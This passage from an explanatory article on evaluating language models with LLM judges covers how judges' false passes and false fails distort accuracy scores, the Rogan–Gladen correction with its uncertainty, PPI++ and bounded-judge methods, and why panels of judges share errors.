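In biology, Gemma was about 5 points better but appeared almost 13 points worse. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order. False fails were the main cause, since Mistral Large rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. (Some of those rejections may be fair, because a model can pick the right letter after poor reasoning.)

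In law, wrong answers marked as correct more than doubled both models' scores. The measured gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly right, but only because the errors in the two scores cancelled out. In engineering, Mistral Large passed 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, and Gemma's lead was measured as 9.3 points when it was really 1.2.

### Whether small models' errors are easier to catch

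Small models may make cruder mistakes than large ones, which would give them a lower f. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 models that answered 4,444 problems and judged one another's answers without references. The judges caught a smaller share of stronger models' errors and accepted only a slightly larger share of their correct answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern on difficult mathematics, where all three judges identified the weakest model's errors most easily.

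The effect can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checking in training, cites a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's, so f was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. With these values and s = 0.95, the models that are right 40% and 80% of the time would score 57% and 93%. The gap would be 35 points, which is closer to the true 40 than the 26 calculated above. Cruder errors therefore make the comparison between a small and a large model fairer, but the small model's score would still be 17 points too high.

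A small model is also more useful when a judge filters its answers if its errors are easy to catch. Zhou and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank by 75.7% after GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong.

This pattern is less likely to help with short facts. A weak model may contradict itself in a long solution, but "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" looks the same whichever model wrote it. Size is also a poor guide to style, because distillation can make a small model write as fluently as a much larger one. In the Arabic results, Yi often failed in obvious ways, such as repeating one phrase endlessly, and the judges seldom disagreed about its answers. The distilled Qwen model scored even lower, but the judges disagreed about its answers more than about any other model's.

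### Correcting the score

If s and f are known, the true accuracy follows from the observed one. The formula above can be rewritten as

observed = f + (s − f) × p,

and subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

p = (observed − f) / (s − f).

For the weaker model in the first example, the formula gives (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.40. For the plain and polished models, it gives (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.60 and (0.675 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.50, which restores the right order. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

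To find s and f, people label a sample of the model's answers as correct or wrong, and the judge grades the same answers. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), s is the share of correct answers in the sample that the judge passed, and f is the share of wrong answers that it passed. If people label 100 answers correct and 100 wrong, and the judge passes 95 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones, s is 0.95 and f is 0.30.

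Each model needs its own sample. Correcting the polished model's score with the plain model's rates would give (0.675 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.68 instead of 0.50. In Fiedler's biology data, using Qwen's rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 13 points to 33, when Gemma was actually ahead.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works when the labelled sample and the test differ in their share of correct answers. A team can therefore add wrong answers to the sample to measure f more precisely, as long as the judge treats wrong answers in the sample and in the test alike. Fiedler's results suggest that this condition often fails when the answers come from another model.

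The correction is also sensitive to small errors when s and f are close. In biology, Mistral Large passed 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so s − f was only 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one point in the observed score into an error of about eleven points. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing s, f and s − f for every model, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when s − f is small or differs between models.

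A difference in s − f that is small enough to be chance can still matter when two models are nearly tied. This happened in mathematics, where the models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 15.6 points.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The labelled sample is limited, so s and f are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to p. Suppose the judge grades n answers, and the sample has m₁ correct and m₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected score, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues give it, is approximately

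[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − p)² × f × (1 − f) / m₀ + p² × s × (1 − s) / m₁] / (s − f)².

The first term comes from the test, the second from the estimate of f and the third from the estimate of s. For the model that is right 40% of the time, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the formula gives

(0.000246 + 0.000756 + 0.000076) / 0.65² = 0.00255.

The square root is 0.05, so the 95% interval is about 40% ± 10 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 56% ± 3 points, a narrower interval that excludes the true value. Judging more answers hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from f. Even an unlimited number would only narrow the corrected interval to about ± 9 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then adding more of whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty.

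In their simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except where the two kinds of error balanced. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

If people label 200 answers anyway, they could just report the share that is correct. If the answers are drawn at random, that gives 40% ± 7 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge's ± 10. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

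### Combining human labels with a judge

Other methods use the human labels directly and the judge only as a supplement. One of them, PPI++, starts from the accuracy in a random labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = accuracy in sample + λ × (pass rate on the other answers − pass rate in sample).

If the judge passes more answers in the rest of the test than in the sample, the sample was probably a little too hard, and the estimate goes up. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. For a useless judge it approaches zero, and the human result barely changes. PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparison and correctly put Gemma ahead in biology. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true figure was 4.8, and its 95% interval started at 5.9, above the true figure.

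In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within limits set by the human labels. If the judge passed 6 of 20 labelled wrong answers, f, the share of wrong answers it passes, would have to lie between about 21% and 43%. With 60 of 200, the limits would narrow to about 27% and 34%. The limits prevent implausible estimates when labels are scarce, but introduce some bias when the true rate lies outside them. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. When they grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and set separate limits for each group, it was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative.

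All of these methods need labels from the population being evaluated, which researchers don't always have. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a judge that had compared 65,704 pairs of review comments, and resampled the judge's error rates 10,000 times to account for their uncertainty. The labelled sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments. The paper had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.

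### Whether more judges help

A panel could reduce false passes without any hand-labelling if its members made different mistakes. Suppose that three judges each pass 10% of wrong answers, independently of one another. At least two of them will pass a given wrong answer with a probability of

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028,

so a majority vote would cut f from 10% to 2.8%. But if 8 of every 100 wrong answers contain a misconception that all three judges share, the vote will pass at least 8%.

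*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often a panel of three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, repeated the errors of a fourth system. That system, Perplexity's Decider, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On the Decider's 84 most confident errors in rating essays, dialogues and other texts, the panel's median repeated the wrong verdict 73 times. For Jev, a similar system, it repeated 82 of 84. Individually, the three judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's errors and 96.0% of Jev's, compared with about half if errors were independent.

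Many of these "errors" are debatable, because the human raters often disagreed with one another. They were unanimous on only five of the Decider's 72 errors on texts with several raters. A smaller test on health questions is clearer, because the doctors were unanimous on all 12 of the Decider's errors. The three judges repeated the Decider's wrong verdict in 16 of 36 possible cases, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Thirteen of those 16 were false passes, although half of the Decider's errors were false fails.

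Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would have happened on less than one item.

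On the first set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These comparisons favour the single judge because Kohli identified the best one from its results on the same questions. The judges' average accuracy on the first set was 67.5%, so a team that didn't know which judge to trust would, on average, have done better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

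Choosing more varied judges may help only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

Panels are better at evening out the quirks of single judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), replacing one judge with another changed the order of about a fifth to a quarter of the model pairs on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. In the Arabic study, averaging the judges' scores reduced the effect of Claude Haiku's strictness.

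Agreement within a panel is still weak evidence that an answer is right. When all of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9% of the time. Human reviewers therefore need to check some answers on which the judges agree. Alsubhi and colleagues' reviewers read 561 answers, about 47 per model. If they had labelled a random sample of that many answers from each model as correct or wrong, they could have estimated each model's accuracy to within about 14 percentage points and begun to measure how many wrong answers the judges passed.
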